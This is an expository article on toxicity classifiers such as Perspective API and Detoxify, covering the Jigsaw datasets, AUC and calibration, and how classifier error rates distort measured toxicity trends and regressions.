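# Measuring changes in toxicity with imperfect classifiers: Detoxify, the Jigsaw datasets and relative trends

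## What toxicity classifiers are and what their scores mean

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that gives a text a score from 0 to 1 for how likely people are to judge it toxic. News sites and social platforms use these models to pick out comments for moderators to check, and researchers use them to score collections of text too large to read. The two that matter most in research are Perspective API, an online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017, and Detoxify, a free software library that the content-moderation company Unitary released in 2020.

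In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. People differ in what they find rude and in what would make them leave, so the only way to establish that a comment is toxic in this sense is to ask them. Researchers usually ask several raters, the people who label texts, who are usually paid crowd workers. The label that researchers then treat as correct, usually the majority vote, is the human reference label.

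### The three Jigsaw datasets

The labelling method goes back to a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected 63 million comments from the talk pages of English Wikipedia, where editors discuss articles and one another's work. They paid crowd workers to label about 116,000 of them, with at least ten workers labelling each comment. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, a majority of raters saw an attack in only 0.9%. To give a model enough examples to learn from, the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, written around the time of the block. The share of attacks among these was 16.9%, which brought the share in the whole labelled collection to 11.7%. Because of this sampling, the 11.7% figure overstates the rate of attacks on Wikipedia by a factor of more than ten.

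Jigsaw's toxicity labels came from the same kind of exercise, but raters answered a different question. *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, an early public release, contains over 100,000 talk-page comments, each rated by several crowd workers as a toxic or healthy contribution. In 2018 Jigsaw released a larger set as the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge on Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts machine-learning competitions. The dataset catalogue for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments that counted towards the competition score. Every comment has a yes-or-no label for toxicity and for each of five subtypes (severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack). A label is "yes" if most raters said so.

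The 2019 challenge used comments from Civil Comments, a commenting plug-in that ran on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Its makers left the comments in an open archive when the service shut down. According to TensorFlow, the competition data contain 1,804,874 comments for training and 97,320 each for validation and testing. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) report in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". "Toxic" meant a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that was somewhat likely to make the rater leave a discussion or give up on sharing a view. "Very Toxic" meant a very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful comment that was very likely to do so. Raters saw each comment on its own, without the comment it replied to. VentureBeat's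 *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that each comment had 3 to 10 raters, out of almost 9,000 in all. A few comments went to thousands of people, partly because Jigsaw used them to check raters' accuracy.

The published label for a news comment is the fraction of raters who called it toxic. If 7 of 10 did, the label is 0.7, whereas the Wikipedia data would have a "yes". Researchers who need a yes or no usually choose a cutoff. A script from Community Data Science, for instance, counts a comment as toxic from 0.5 upwards. Borkan and colleagues report that 8% of the news comments were toxic.

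For about 450,000 of the news comments, raters also marked which genders, sexual orientations, religions, ethnic groups and disabilities each comment mentioned, so that developers could test whether a model gives high scores to harmless sentences merely because they name a group.

For its 2020 multilingual challenge, Jigsaw supplied Wikipedia comments in Turkish, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and French, with 8,000 for validation and 63,812 for testing. These again had majority labels. The training data were only in English, and *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports that many competitors therefore trained on translations.

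Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the labels don't match Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. They object that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the annotation scheme let raters apply the label on either ground alone. The wording of the "Toxic" option does join the two conditions, so the objection must rest on other parts of the scheme or on how raters applied it. The wording does differ from the definition in a smaller way, because the definition concerns whether "someone" would leave, while the raters answered for themselves.

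### Detoxify and its AUC scores

The winners of the Kaggle competitions mostly combined several models and averaged their scores. When Unitary looked for these models, it found that nobody had released any of them, as its staff relate in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*. The company trained its own, one for each challenge. It started in each case from a transformer, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and tuned it on the labelled comments. Hanu and Thewlis, in *Detoxify*, report these results:

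| Model | Starting network | Training comments | Score | Best on Kaggle | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | BERT | Wikipedia (2018) | 98.64 | 98.86 | AUC, averaged over six labels |
| unbiased | RoBERTa | Wikipedia and Civil Comments | 93.74 | 94.73 | overall AUC combined with AUCs for identity groups |
| multilingual | XLM-RoBERTa | both sets, with translations | 92.11 | 95.36 | AUC for toxicity in six languages |

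All three models return a score for toxicity and separate scores for severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack. The unbiased and multilingual models add one for sexually explicit content. The three test scores in the table come from different test sets and different formulas, so they cannot be used to rank the models, even though the original model has the highest. The multilingual model's test score varies by language, from 89.18 for Italian to 97.19 for Turkish.

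AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A model that guesses has an AUC of 50%, and a perfect model has 100%. The multilingual model's AUC of 92.11% means that it scores the toxic comment higher in about 92 of 100 such pairs.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged, but no comment would then score above 0.1, and a moderator who acts on everything above 0.5 would never act. AUC also doesn't depend on how common toxic comments are, because it always compares one toxic comment with one non-toxic comment. Borkan and colleagues count this as a strength, and it is one for comparing models, but it means that a high AUC is no evidence that a classifier will count toxic comments correctly. Unitary tested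 its models mostly on the competitions' own test sets, and its *How well can we detoxify comments online?* warns that the models are likely to behave unexpectedly on text from elsewhere.

### What a score of 0.7 means

AUC does not measure calibration, which is how closely scores match real frequencies. A classifier is calibrated on a collection of texts if 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are toxic, and likewise for every other score.

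Even when a model is well calibrated, the meaning of its scores depends on what it learned to predict. Wulczyn and colleagues trained some models on the majority verdict and others on the share of raters who saw an attack. A score from the first kind estimates the chance that most raters would call the comment an attack, while a score from the second estimates the fraction of raters who would. If 7 of 10 raters call a comment an attack, the ideal scores are 1.0 and 0.7. The models trained on shares were also better at predicting the majority verdict. Such disagreement among raters is common. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports some form of it on 85% of comments.

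Perspective's documentation encouraged readers to interpret a score as the share of people who would find a text toxic. A user on Detoxify's GitHub page quotes it as explaining that "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. The reply there is that Detoxify's scores are probabilities of a similar kind. Hartmann and colleagues reject this interpretation for Perspective. They point out that Jigsaw's technical documentation describes scores normalised on a set of texts that was half toxic and half not, a balance hardly any real collection has.

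Such a mismatch changes the probability of toxicity that a score corresponds to, even though the classifier is the same. Suppose a score of 0.7 is exactly right on the half-and-half set, so that 70% of texts with that score are toxic. A toxic text is then 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely as a non-toxic one to get that score. If toxic and non-toxic texts each keep the same spread of scores in a collection where 8% of texts are toxic, as in Civil Comments, the odds that a text scored at 0.7 is toxic are 2.3 × 8/92, or about 0.2, which is a probability of 17%. Where only 1% of texts are toxic, the probability is about 2%.

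### Perspective API and its closure

Perspective still became the standard instrument. It was free and fast, covered 18 languages, and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 mainly tested Perspective or compared other systems with it. Another 61 used it to evaluate large language models, 50 to study online discussion, and 29 to filter toxic text out of language models' training data. The remaining 18 were critiques.

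The service will end on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues call Detoxify the most used open alternative. Because Unitary trained Detoxify on Jigsaw's comments, researchers who switch to it keep Jigsaw's concept of toxicity but get different scores.

### Thresholds and error rates

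Most studies turn scores into counts by choosing a threshold and counting every text that scores above it as toxic. An answer on Detoxify's GitHub page suggests 0.7 as a starting point and adds that the right value depends on which mistakes the user can tolerate. The Community Data Science script uses 0.5 for Perspective's scores, and neither number is a standard.

With a threshold, the classifier can make two kinds of error. The table below shows an invented but realistic example of 1,000 comments, 80 of which the raters judged toxic.

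| | Toxic (human reference label) | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 64 | 46 | 110 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 874 | 890 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The prevalence is the share of texts that are toxic under the human reference label, here 80 of 1,000, or 8%. The flag rate is the share that the classifier counts as toxic, 110 of 1,000, or 11%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic texts that it flags, 64 of 80, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic texts that it flags, 46 of 920, or 5%. A higher threshold generally lowers both rates, since fewer texts of either kind get past it. The four quantities hang together in one equation:

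flag rate = TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)

In the table this gives a flag rate of 0.80 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.92 = 0.11, more than a third above the true prevalence of 0.08. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless comment in twenty, but there are so many harmless comments that these false positives outnumber the toxic comments it misses. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 1%, close to what Wulczyn and colleagues found for personal attacks in their random sample, the flag rate would be about 5.8%, nearly six times the true prevalence, and about six of every seven flagged comments would be harmless.

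### How much, and how much more

An absolute measurement estimates how much toxic text there is, such as the share of a newspaper's comments that are toxic. The classifier in the table puts this share at 11%, while the raters put it at 8%, and its estimate would be far worse on a site with fewer toxic comments. A relative measurement estimates how toxicity differs between two times, groups, systems or conditions, such as before and after the newspaper dropped its registration rule. The same poor classifier may be good enough for this, because its false alarms inflate the count in both periods and only the difference matters. This works if the classifier makes its mistakes at the same rates in both periods, which is not guaranteed.

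Amplification is also relative. It means an increase in toxicity from what enters a process to what leaves it, or compared with the same process without the suspected cause. Suppose a language model rewrites 1,000 comments, then rewrites its own versions, and so on for ten rounds. If raters would call 80 of the originals toxic and 120 of the final versions, the rewriting has amplified toxicity. On social media, the second kind of comparison is often the natural one. If a platform orders posts by how many replies it expects them to get, a researcher can test whether the ordering amplifies toxicity by comparing what people see in that feed with what they would have seen had the platform shown the newest posts first. A high level of toxicity in the ranked feed isn't enough to show amplification, because the accounts that people follow may be just as toxic in any order. Still, ordering by expected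 replies could plausibly amplify toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite research on Twitter in which toxic conversations tended to grow larger and deeper trees of replies, and this ordering would push such conversations up even if nobody intended it to.

Toxicity, as raters and classifiers assess it, is a judgement about wording, while harm is an effect on people, and either can occur without the other. Unitary reports that Detoxify gives "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a toxicity score of 99.70%, and 0.05% without the word "stupid", though the first version seems unlikely to hurt anyone. A bland sentence posted with a racist image can do harm that a text classifier cannot detect. Evidence of harm has to come from people. In a Wikimedia Foundation survey that Wulczyn and colleagues cite, 54% of those who had experienced online harassment said that they took less part in the project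 where it happened. That fits the part of Jigsaw's definition about leaving a discussion. An experiment that Hartmann and colleagues describe fits it less well, because people spent less time on their social media feeds when toxic posts were removed.

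## When classifier errors cancel in a comparison and when they do not

If a classifier has the same true positive rate and false positive rate in both collections, the measured difference between them is too small but has the right sign. If the rates differ between the collections, the measured difference can be wrong in either direction.

Write p for the prevalence and q for the flag rate. The equation from the previous section rearranges to

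q = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

A collection with no toxic texts has a flag rate equal to the FPR, and each percentage-point increase in the share of toxic texts raises the flag rate by TPR − FPR percentage points.

### Equal error rates on both sides

Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.05, and toxicity on a forum doubles from 4% to 8%. The flag rate goes from 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.04 = 7.6% to 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.08 = 10.2%. A true rise of 4 points appears as a rise of 2.6. In general,

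q₂ − q₁ = (TPR − FPR) × (p₂ − p₁)

The factor, TPR minus FPR, is below 1 for any imperfect classifier and above 0 for any classifier that flags toxic texts more often than non-toxic ones. The measured difference is therefore smaller than the true difference but has the same sign. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that grade the output of other language models. If the grader has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 for both systems under test, the measured difference between them is 0.85 times the true difference.

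Even in this favourable case the errors don't cancel completely. The classifier on the forum overstates toxicity by 3.6 points when the prevalence is 4% and by 2.2 points when it is 8%, so the measured rise is 1.4 points too small. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) takes from epidemiology the general rule that the bias in a comparison comes from the difference between the two sides' signed errors, which overall accuracy does not reveal. Equal error rates leave no bias only when the prevalence is the same on both sides, in which case the researcher correctly finds no difference.

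Ratios suffer more than differences. The doubling on the forum appears as 10.2/7.6, a factor of 1.34. The algebra shows why:

q₂/q₁ = (p₂ + k)/(p₁ + k), where k = FPR/(TPR − FPR)

Here k is 0.077, so the measured ratio equals the ratio of the true rates after adding 7.7 percentage points to each. In the next table, the TPR stays at 0.70 and the true rate still rises from 4% to 8%, and only the FPR varies.

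| FPR | Flag rate before | Flag rate after | Measured rise (true: 4 points) | Measured ratio (true: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 2.8 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 2.8 | 1.73 |
| 0.05 | 7.6% | 10.2% | 2.6 | 1.34 |
| 0.10 | 12.4% | 14.8% | 2.4 | 1.19 |

If the FPR is zero, k is zero and the ratio is exact, however many toxic texts the classifier misses. A classifier that found only one toxic comment in ten would flag 0.4% of comments and then 0.8%, which is still a doubling. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, make the same point about diagnosis codes in medical records, which miss many patients but rarely label a healthy person as ill. But the FPR has to be very close to zero. In simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, the estimated effect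 of a vaccine was off by at most 3% when there were no false positives and the TPR was the same in both groups. An FPR of 1% made the vaccine look less effective in every scenario, with a median bias between 8% and 38%.

A higher TPR brings the measured change only slightly closer to the true change. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation* gives an example with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, in which a true doubling from 5% to 10% appears as a factor of 1.46. Classifiers understate the change more when toxicity is rarer. If the prevalence doubles from 0.5% to 1% and the TPR is 0.70, the measured factor is 1.26 at an FPR of 0.01 and 1.06 at an FPR of 0.05.

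A researcher who knows both error rates can turn the formula around:

p = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) lists this as the Adjusted Count method. Applied to the forum, it recovers the prevalences of 4% and 8%. The method relies on error rates estimated on other texts, and mistakes in those rates distort the ratio much more than the difference. If the researcher uses an FPR of 0.06 when the true value is 0.05, the corrected prevalences are 2.5% and 6.6%. The difference is still nearly right at 4.1 points, but the ratio rises from 2 to 2.6. With a larger mistake, the formula can return a negative prevalence.

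A classifier that gives the correct total at one point can still get the change wrong. In an example from Goldstein and colleagues, a test with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.10 gives exactly the right count at a prevalence of 25%, because it misses as many cases as it falsely flags. At a true prevalence of 10% it gives 16%, so a fall from 25% to 10% would look like a fall to 16%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same pattern for LLM labelers, whose raw rates are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high.

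### Mean scores

Many studies skip the threshold and average the scores. The algebra is the same, with two averages in place of the two error rates. Let m₁ be the mean score of the toxic texts and m₀ the mean score of the non-toxic ones. Then

mean score = m₀ + (m₁ − m₀) × p

If m₁ and m₀ are the same on both sides of the comparison, the measured difference equals the true difference in prevalence multiplied by m₁ − m₀. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) gives the correction, which subtracts m₀ from the measured value and divides the result by m₁ − m₀.

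The same 30% rise in mean score can correspond to different rises in prevalence, because the percentage depends on m₀, which differs between classifiers. If a collection has a prevalence of 4% and a classifier has m₁ = 0.65 and m₀ = 0.10, the mean score is 0.122. A 30% rise takes it to 0.159, which corresponds to a prevalence of 10.7%, an increase by a factor of 2.7. For a classifier with the same m₁ but an m₀ of 0.02, a 30% rise corresponds to a prevalence of 6.2%, an increase by a factor of 1.5. The first classifier's mean would also rise by 30% if prevalence stayed at 4% and the average score of non-toxic comments rose from 0.10 to 0.138. That could happen if comments became blunter but raters would label no more of them toxic. A researcher may well want to know about such a change, even though prevalence hasn't risen.

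Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, simulated a collection in which 20% of the items belonged to the category of interest. The classifier separated the two kinds of item well, but averaging its raw scores gave an estimate of 39.7%. In their second collection, the true share was 60%, and the score distributions they used imply an average of about 61%. Although the second estimate is nearly correct, comparing the two would show a rise of about 55% when the true share had tripled.

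### When the error rates stay the same

The same classifier can have different error rates on the two sides of a comparison. Its TPR is an average over the toxic texts in a particular collection, so it changes when those texts change. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of comments with slurs and threats, and 45% of sarcastic insults. If half of a forum's toxic comments are of each kind, the TPR is 70%. If slurs and threats grow to four fifths of the toxic comments, the TPR rises to 85%. The flag rate then rises by 1.2 points even if the share of toxic comments stays at 8%, though the forum may have become nastier.

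Wu and Resnick contrast the assumption of equal error rates with that of equal calibration, under which texts with a given score are equally likely to be toxic in both collections. Equal error rates are plausible when the category comes first and shapes the text, as when a customer decides whether to recommend a product and then writes the review. Equal calibration is more plausible when readers judge a finished text, as when other customers vote on whether the review was helpful. Jigsaw's toxicity labels are judgements that raters make after reading a comment, which favours equal calibration. But a commenter may also decide to insult someone before choosing the words, which favours equal error rates.

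A measured difference understates the true one under equal error rates and exaggerates it under equal calibration. At a prevalence of 4%, the classifier from the forum example flags 76 of 1,000 comments, of which 28 (37%) are toxic. Among the 924 others, 12 (1.3%) are toxic. If the flag rate then rises to 10.2%, equal error rates imply that the prevalence has doubled to 8%, a rise of 4 points compared with the measured 2.6. Under equal calibration, 37% of the 102 flagged comments and 1.3% of the other 898 are toxic, which makes about 49 in 1,000, or 4.9%. The true rise is then only 0.9 points, about a third of the measured rise. In this case, the TPR has risen from 70% to 76% and the FPR from 5% to 6.8%.

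The choice between assuming equal calibration and assuming equal error rates matters less with a better classifier. In one of Wu and Resnick's simulations, the error rates were equal and the true prevalence was 60%. Wrongly assuming equal calibration gave an estimate of 53% with a strong classifier and 24% with a weak one. In simulations with equal calibration, wrongly assuming equal error rates gave 63% with the strong classifier, where the true prevalence was 60%, and 98% with the weak one, where it was 33%.

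Sometimes the thing under study directly changes the classifier's error rates. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, point out that forums use Perspective for moderation, so the same tool can both shape a discussion and measure it. If a site with 8% toxic comments starts deleting everything that a classifier with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.05 flags, 2.7% of the remaining comments will be toxic. A researcher who applies the same classifier at the same threshold will measure a fall from 10.2% to zero.

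*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls comparisons between language models more fragile than the evaluation of a single model, because the judge's error rates on one model's answers may not hold for another's. On social media, error rates can also change when the mix of groups posting changes, since classifiers misread some dialects more often than others.

A classifier's errors can differ between periods or groups even when it has no information about which one a text comes from. In *Reflection on modern methods*, van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) reject the equivalent assumption in epidemiology, where researchers often assume that blind measurement makes errors equal. They warn that errors can also become unequal when a researcher divides a continuous measure into categories, as a threshold does with toxicity scores. Noise in the scores mostly misclassifies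 texts close to the threshold, so a collection with many borderline comments will have more errors than one with few, even if the noise is the same in both. Goldstein and colleagues consider unequal error rates the most defensible default assumption, given how imprecisely researchers usually know the rates.

### The parts of a measured trend

Classifier errors are unstructured if their rates are the same in everything being compared, and structured if their rates differ. Statisticians call structured errors differential misclassification. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) gives an exact formula for how each type affects a measured trend.

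The formula covers every linear trend, meaning any weighted sum of labels whose weights add up to zero. One example is the difference in mean label between two periods, where each of the n₂ texts in the later period has weight 1/n₂ and each of the n₁ texts in the earlier period has weight −1/n₁. Another is the slope of a straight line relating toxicity to reply level, where level 0 is the comment that opens a thread, level 1 is a reply to it, and so on.

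The derivation is short. A flag is 1 or 0. For each toxic text, write the flag as the overall TPR plus a remainder, and for each non-toxic text as the overall FPR plus a remainder. Then add up all the flags with their weights. The weights of the toxic texts sum to the trend in the human reference labels. Because all the weights together sum to zero, those of the non-toxic texts sum to minus that trend. The result is

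measured trend = (TPR − FPR) × human-labelled trend + S(FP) + S(TP)

S(FP) is the weighted sum of the remainders among non-toxic texts, and S(TP) is the same sum among toxic texts. If false positives are equally common at every reply level, S(FP) is zero apart from chance, and if they become more common deeper in the thread, it is positive. S(TP) is likewise zero apart from chance if the classifier catches the same share of toxic texts at every level, and positive if it catches a larger share deeper in the thread. Error rates that are the same at every level therefore only shrink the measured trend, apart from chance. If the classifier shows a trend where there is none, or reverses a real one, by more than chance can produce, the difference must come from S(FP) or S(TP).

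Yue and Vance illustrate this with a labeler that finds 80% of toxic comments at every reply level. At every level from 0 to 6, 10% of comments are toxic, so there is no true trend. The FPR is 5% at level 0 and rises by one percentage point per level. The flag rate is therefore 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 12.5% at level 0 and 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.11 × 0.90 = 17.9% at level 6. The researcher would report that toxicity rises by 0.9 percentage points per level, and all of that rise is S(FP).

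This labeler would pass the usual checks. If all levels are equally common, it agrees with the human reference labels on 90.8% of comments. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here chance would produce 77.84% agreement, so kappa is (0.908 − 0.7784)/(1 − 0.7784) = 0.58. That is higher than the 0.43 that Yue and Vance found between a single Civil Comments rater and the majority of that comment's other raters.

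Correcting for the overall error rates makes the false trend larger. In the example, the overall FPR is 8%, so the corrected trend is 0.9 / (0.80 − 0.08) = 1.25 points per level. Dividing by TPR − FPR undoes the shrinking, but it also scales up S(FP) and S(TP). Yue and Vance found the same effect with real labels from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, where the correction turned a false rise of 0.93 points per level into one of 2.02.

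When toxicity is rare, a change in the FPR affects the flag rate far more than an equal change in the TPR. At a prevalence of 4%, one additional point of FPR raises the flag rate by 0.96 points, while one additional point of TPR raises it by 0.04. If the FPR had risen from 5% to 7.7% on the forum from the first example, the flag rate would have gone from 7.6% to 10.2% without any change in toxicity. If the FPR had fallen from 5% to 2.2% while toxicity doubled, the flag rate would have stayed at about 7.6%. Someone who has only the flag rates can't distinguish these cases from the ones in which the error rates stayed constant.

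A classifier can agree closely with raters and still get a trend badly wrong. Yue and Vance calculated the possible range of error for about 1.25 million Civil Comments posts, in which the raters' labels show toxicity falling by 0.12 points per reply level. If a labeler had a kappa of 0.9 and flagged as many comments as the raters did, its trend could be anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. The trend would reach those extremes only if every mistake fell on the comments with the most extreme weights, which is unlikely with real errors. Among the LLM labelers and classifiers that Yue and Vance tested, higher agreement usually went with smaller distortions, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the sign of a trend. High agreement is therefore some reassurance that a measured trend is right, but it is far from proof.

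### The belief that errors only weaken findings

Researchers often assume that misclassification can only hide or weaken a real relationship, so a relationship that shows up despite the noise must be real and is probably stronger than it looks. This idea goes back to Spearman. As van Smeden and colleagues recount, he showed more than a century ago that random measurement error lowers the correlation between two variables by a predictable amount, and some statisticians have called the effect an iron law. The shrinking of differences described earlier in this section is an example of this effect.

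TeBlunthuis and colleagues describe how classifier errors affect regression, the standard method for estimating how an outcome depends on other variables. In a least-squares regression with one explanatory variable, errors that are unrelated to everything else in the analysis are sure to be conservative, meaning that they bias the estimate toward zero. With several explanatory variables, or in a nonlinear model, even unrelated errors can push an estimate away from zero. Errors that are related to other parts of the analysis can bias it in either direction.

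Unstructured error can create a false finding, as in this invented example. Moderators on a site delete every toxic comment and nothing else. There, 20% of anonymous comments and 5% of comments under real names are toxic. A researcher wants to know whether the moderators treat anonymous users more harshly. To hold toxicity constant, the researcher compares only comments that a classifier with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.05 did not flag. Toxic comments that the classifier missed make up 7.3% of the unflagged anonymous comments and 1.6% of the unflagged named ones. The moderators delete all of these, so unflagged anonymous comments are deleted more than four times as often, even though the moderators apply the same rule to both groups and the classifier's error rates are identical for both. The difference arises because selecting unflagged comments only partly held toxicity constant.

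TeBlunthuis and colleagues demonstrate the problem on real data. They took 448,000 Civil Comments posts with identity labels, and used the raters' majority view on whether each comment was toxic and whether it disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. The data also include each comment's number of likes. In November 2022 they had Perspective classify the same comments. By the usual standards it did very well, with an accuracy of 92% and an F1 score of 0.79. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of toxic comments that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. F1 is more informative than accuracy here because only 8% of Civil Comments as a whole are toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be correct for about 92% of them.

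They then ran the same logistic regression, a nonlinear model for yes-or-no outcomes, once with Perspective's labels and once with the raters'. It predicted whether a comment was toxic from its likes, from identity disclosure and from the combination of the two. With Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less likely to be toxic, but with the raters' labels there was no detectable relationship.

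In another regression on the same comments, the researchers predicted identity disclosure from likes and toxicity. This time the classifier hid a relationship instead of creating one. With Perspective's labels, likes seemed to have no direct relationship with identity disclosure once the model took toxicity into account, but the raters' labels showed that there was one.

Perspective was more likely to wrongly flag a comment that disclosed a racial or ethnic identity, with a correlation of 0.121 between error and disclosure. The correlation between error and likes was only 0.007, but even that is statistically significant in 448,000 comments, which may be how the false relationship with likes arose. The demonstration shows that a relationship found with an accurate classifier need not exist in the human labels. It doesn't show that Perspective's labels ruin most analyses, because the false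 effect was small and the demonstration treats the raters' majority vote as the truth.

Classifier errors bias a comparison more when they depend more strongly on the variables being studied. In one simulation by TeBlunthuis and colleagues, a classifier with 74% accuracy made fewer false positives and more false negatives as the outcome variable increased, and the uncorrected estimate had the opposite sign from the true effect. Few researchers look for this bias. Of 48 studies with text classifiers that the same team reviewed, 85% reported performance figures such as precision or recall, but only 19% mentioned that misclassification might affect their results, and only one corrected for it.

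Selective publication is another exception to the iron law. Noisy measurements make estimates vary more from study to study, and if researchers report only the statistically significant ones, they select those that came out large by chance. Van Smeden and colleagues note that the published effects can then be substantial overestimates, even where the errors shrink effects on average.

### Why larger samples do not help

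A large sample makes up for one effect of unstructured error, the reduced ability to detect a change. On the forum where toxicity doubles from 4% to 8%, the classifier shrinks the measured difference and its false positives add noise. A researcher therefore needs about 3.4 times as many comments to detect the rise as reliably as with human labels, which a classifier can easily label. A poor measure can require a much larger increase, and van Smeden and colleagues cite cases that require 50 times the sample or more.

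Structured error doesn't average out. Adding texts brings the estimate closer to the value the classifier would give on an unlimited supply of them, but structured error makes that value wrong. In Yue and Vance's example of constant toxicity, the flag rate is 12.5% at level 0 and 13.4% at level 1. With 1,000 comments at each level, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.9 points, so a researcher would rightly not report a rise. With 100,000 at each level, the margin is 0.3 points, and the false rise of 0.9 points is statistically significant.

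Yue and Vance observed this on Civil Comments. They drew samples of different sizes and tested whether toxicity in each rose significantly with reply level, fell significantly or did neither. The result from Claude Haiku's labels differed from the result from the raters' labels in 70% of samples of 10,000 comments and in all samples of 100,000. The share of samples in which Haiku's labels showed a significant trend in the opposite direction from the raters' grew from 7% to 48%.

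## Choosing a classifier and keeping it fixed

A larger sample doesn't remove structured error, so researchers have to limit that error when they choose and set up the classifier. The classifier has to respond to what they are studying, and they have to score every text in the comparison with the same version and settings.

### Does the classifier measure the right thing?

Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, applied a classifier to all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress posted since 2009 and found a 23% increase in incivility over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list this among the studies that used Perspective's toxicity score to measure a concept other than toxicity without discussing the mismatch.

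Gervais, Dye and Chin tested that substitution in *Incivility or Invalidity?* (2025) by comparing Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coders' judgements of political incivility. According to Hartmann and colleagues, F1 never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold. This means that at most a third of the flagged tweets were uncivil, or that the classifier found at most a third of the uncivil ones, or both. TeBlunthuis and colleagues got an F1 of 0.79 on Civil Comments, where the human labels follow Jigsaw's own scheme.

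Part of that gap may exist because F1 falls as the category becomes rarer. The forum classifier from the previous section, with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.05, would have an F1 of 0.48 at a prevalence of 4% and 0.34 at 2%. A low F1 doesn't prove that the 23% rise is false, since the errors could have been equally common in every year. But with so many errors, the scores alone can't rule out that a fairly small change in the kind of tweet politicians write produced the rise.

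Hede, Agarwal and colleagues had already warned about the same substitution in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021), which found Perspective inadequate for analysing incivility in news programmes. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, annotators read 51 transcripts from PBS NewsHour, The Rachel Maddow Show and Hannity, and rated passages on scales such as "polite/rude", which the researchers combined into a score from 1 to 10. Perspective's scores did not reflect differences among the more civil passages, so a programme could become noticeably ruder over the years without any change in its average score. Hede and colleagues also point out that developers had validated such tools for helping moderators find bad comments, but nobody had validated them for measuring average civility over a period.

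The best way to check a classifier is to have people label a sample from the collection under study, using the study's own definition of toxicity. A good result on a public benchmark is weaker evidence. If the benchmark's labels come from Jigsaw's annotation scheme, the result mostly shows that the classifier has learned that scheme.

### The alternatives to Perspective

Perspective closes at the end of 2026, so a new study needs another tool. The main options differ in who controls the model and who defines toxicity.

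| Tool | Cost | Model | Version | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | free until it closes | closed | changes without notice | Jigsaw's |
| Detoxify | free, runs on the researcher's computer | open | researcher can keep a copy | Jigsaw's, through its labels |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | free | closed | one fixed name, but the model behind it may change | OpenAI's thirteen categories |
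| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | free to download, but need more computing power | open weights | researcher can keep a copy of model and prompt | whoever writes the prompt |
| LLM labelers | usually a fee that depends on text length | open or closed | depends on the provider | whoever writes the prompt |

Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are guard models, language models trained to check text against a written policy. The researcher supplies the policy, so a study of political incivility can use its own definition of that term. Hartmann and colleagues warn that researchers track prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. They recommend open models with clear version numbers, and advise anyone who uses an LLM labeler to publish its prompt and settings. They think relying on OpenAI's endpoint would repeat the dependence on Perspective, because the endpoint is also free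 and outside the researcher's control.

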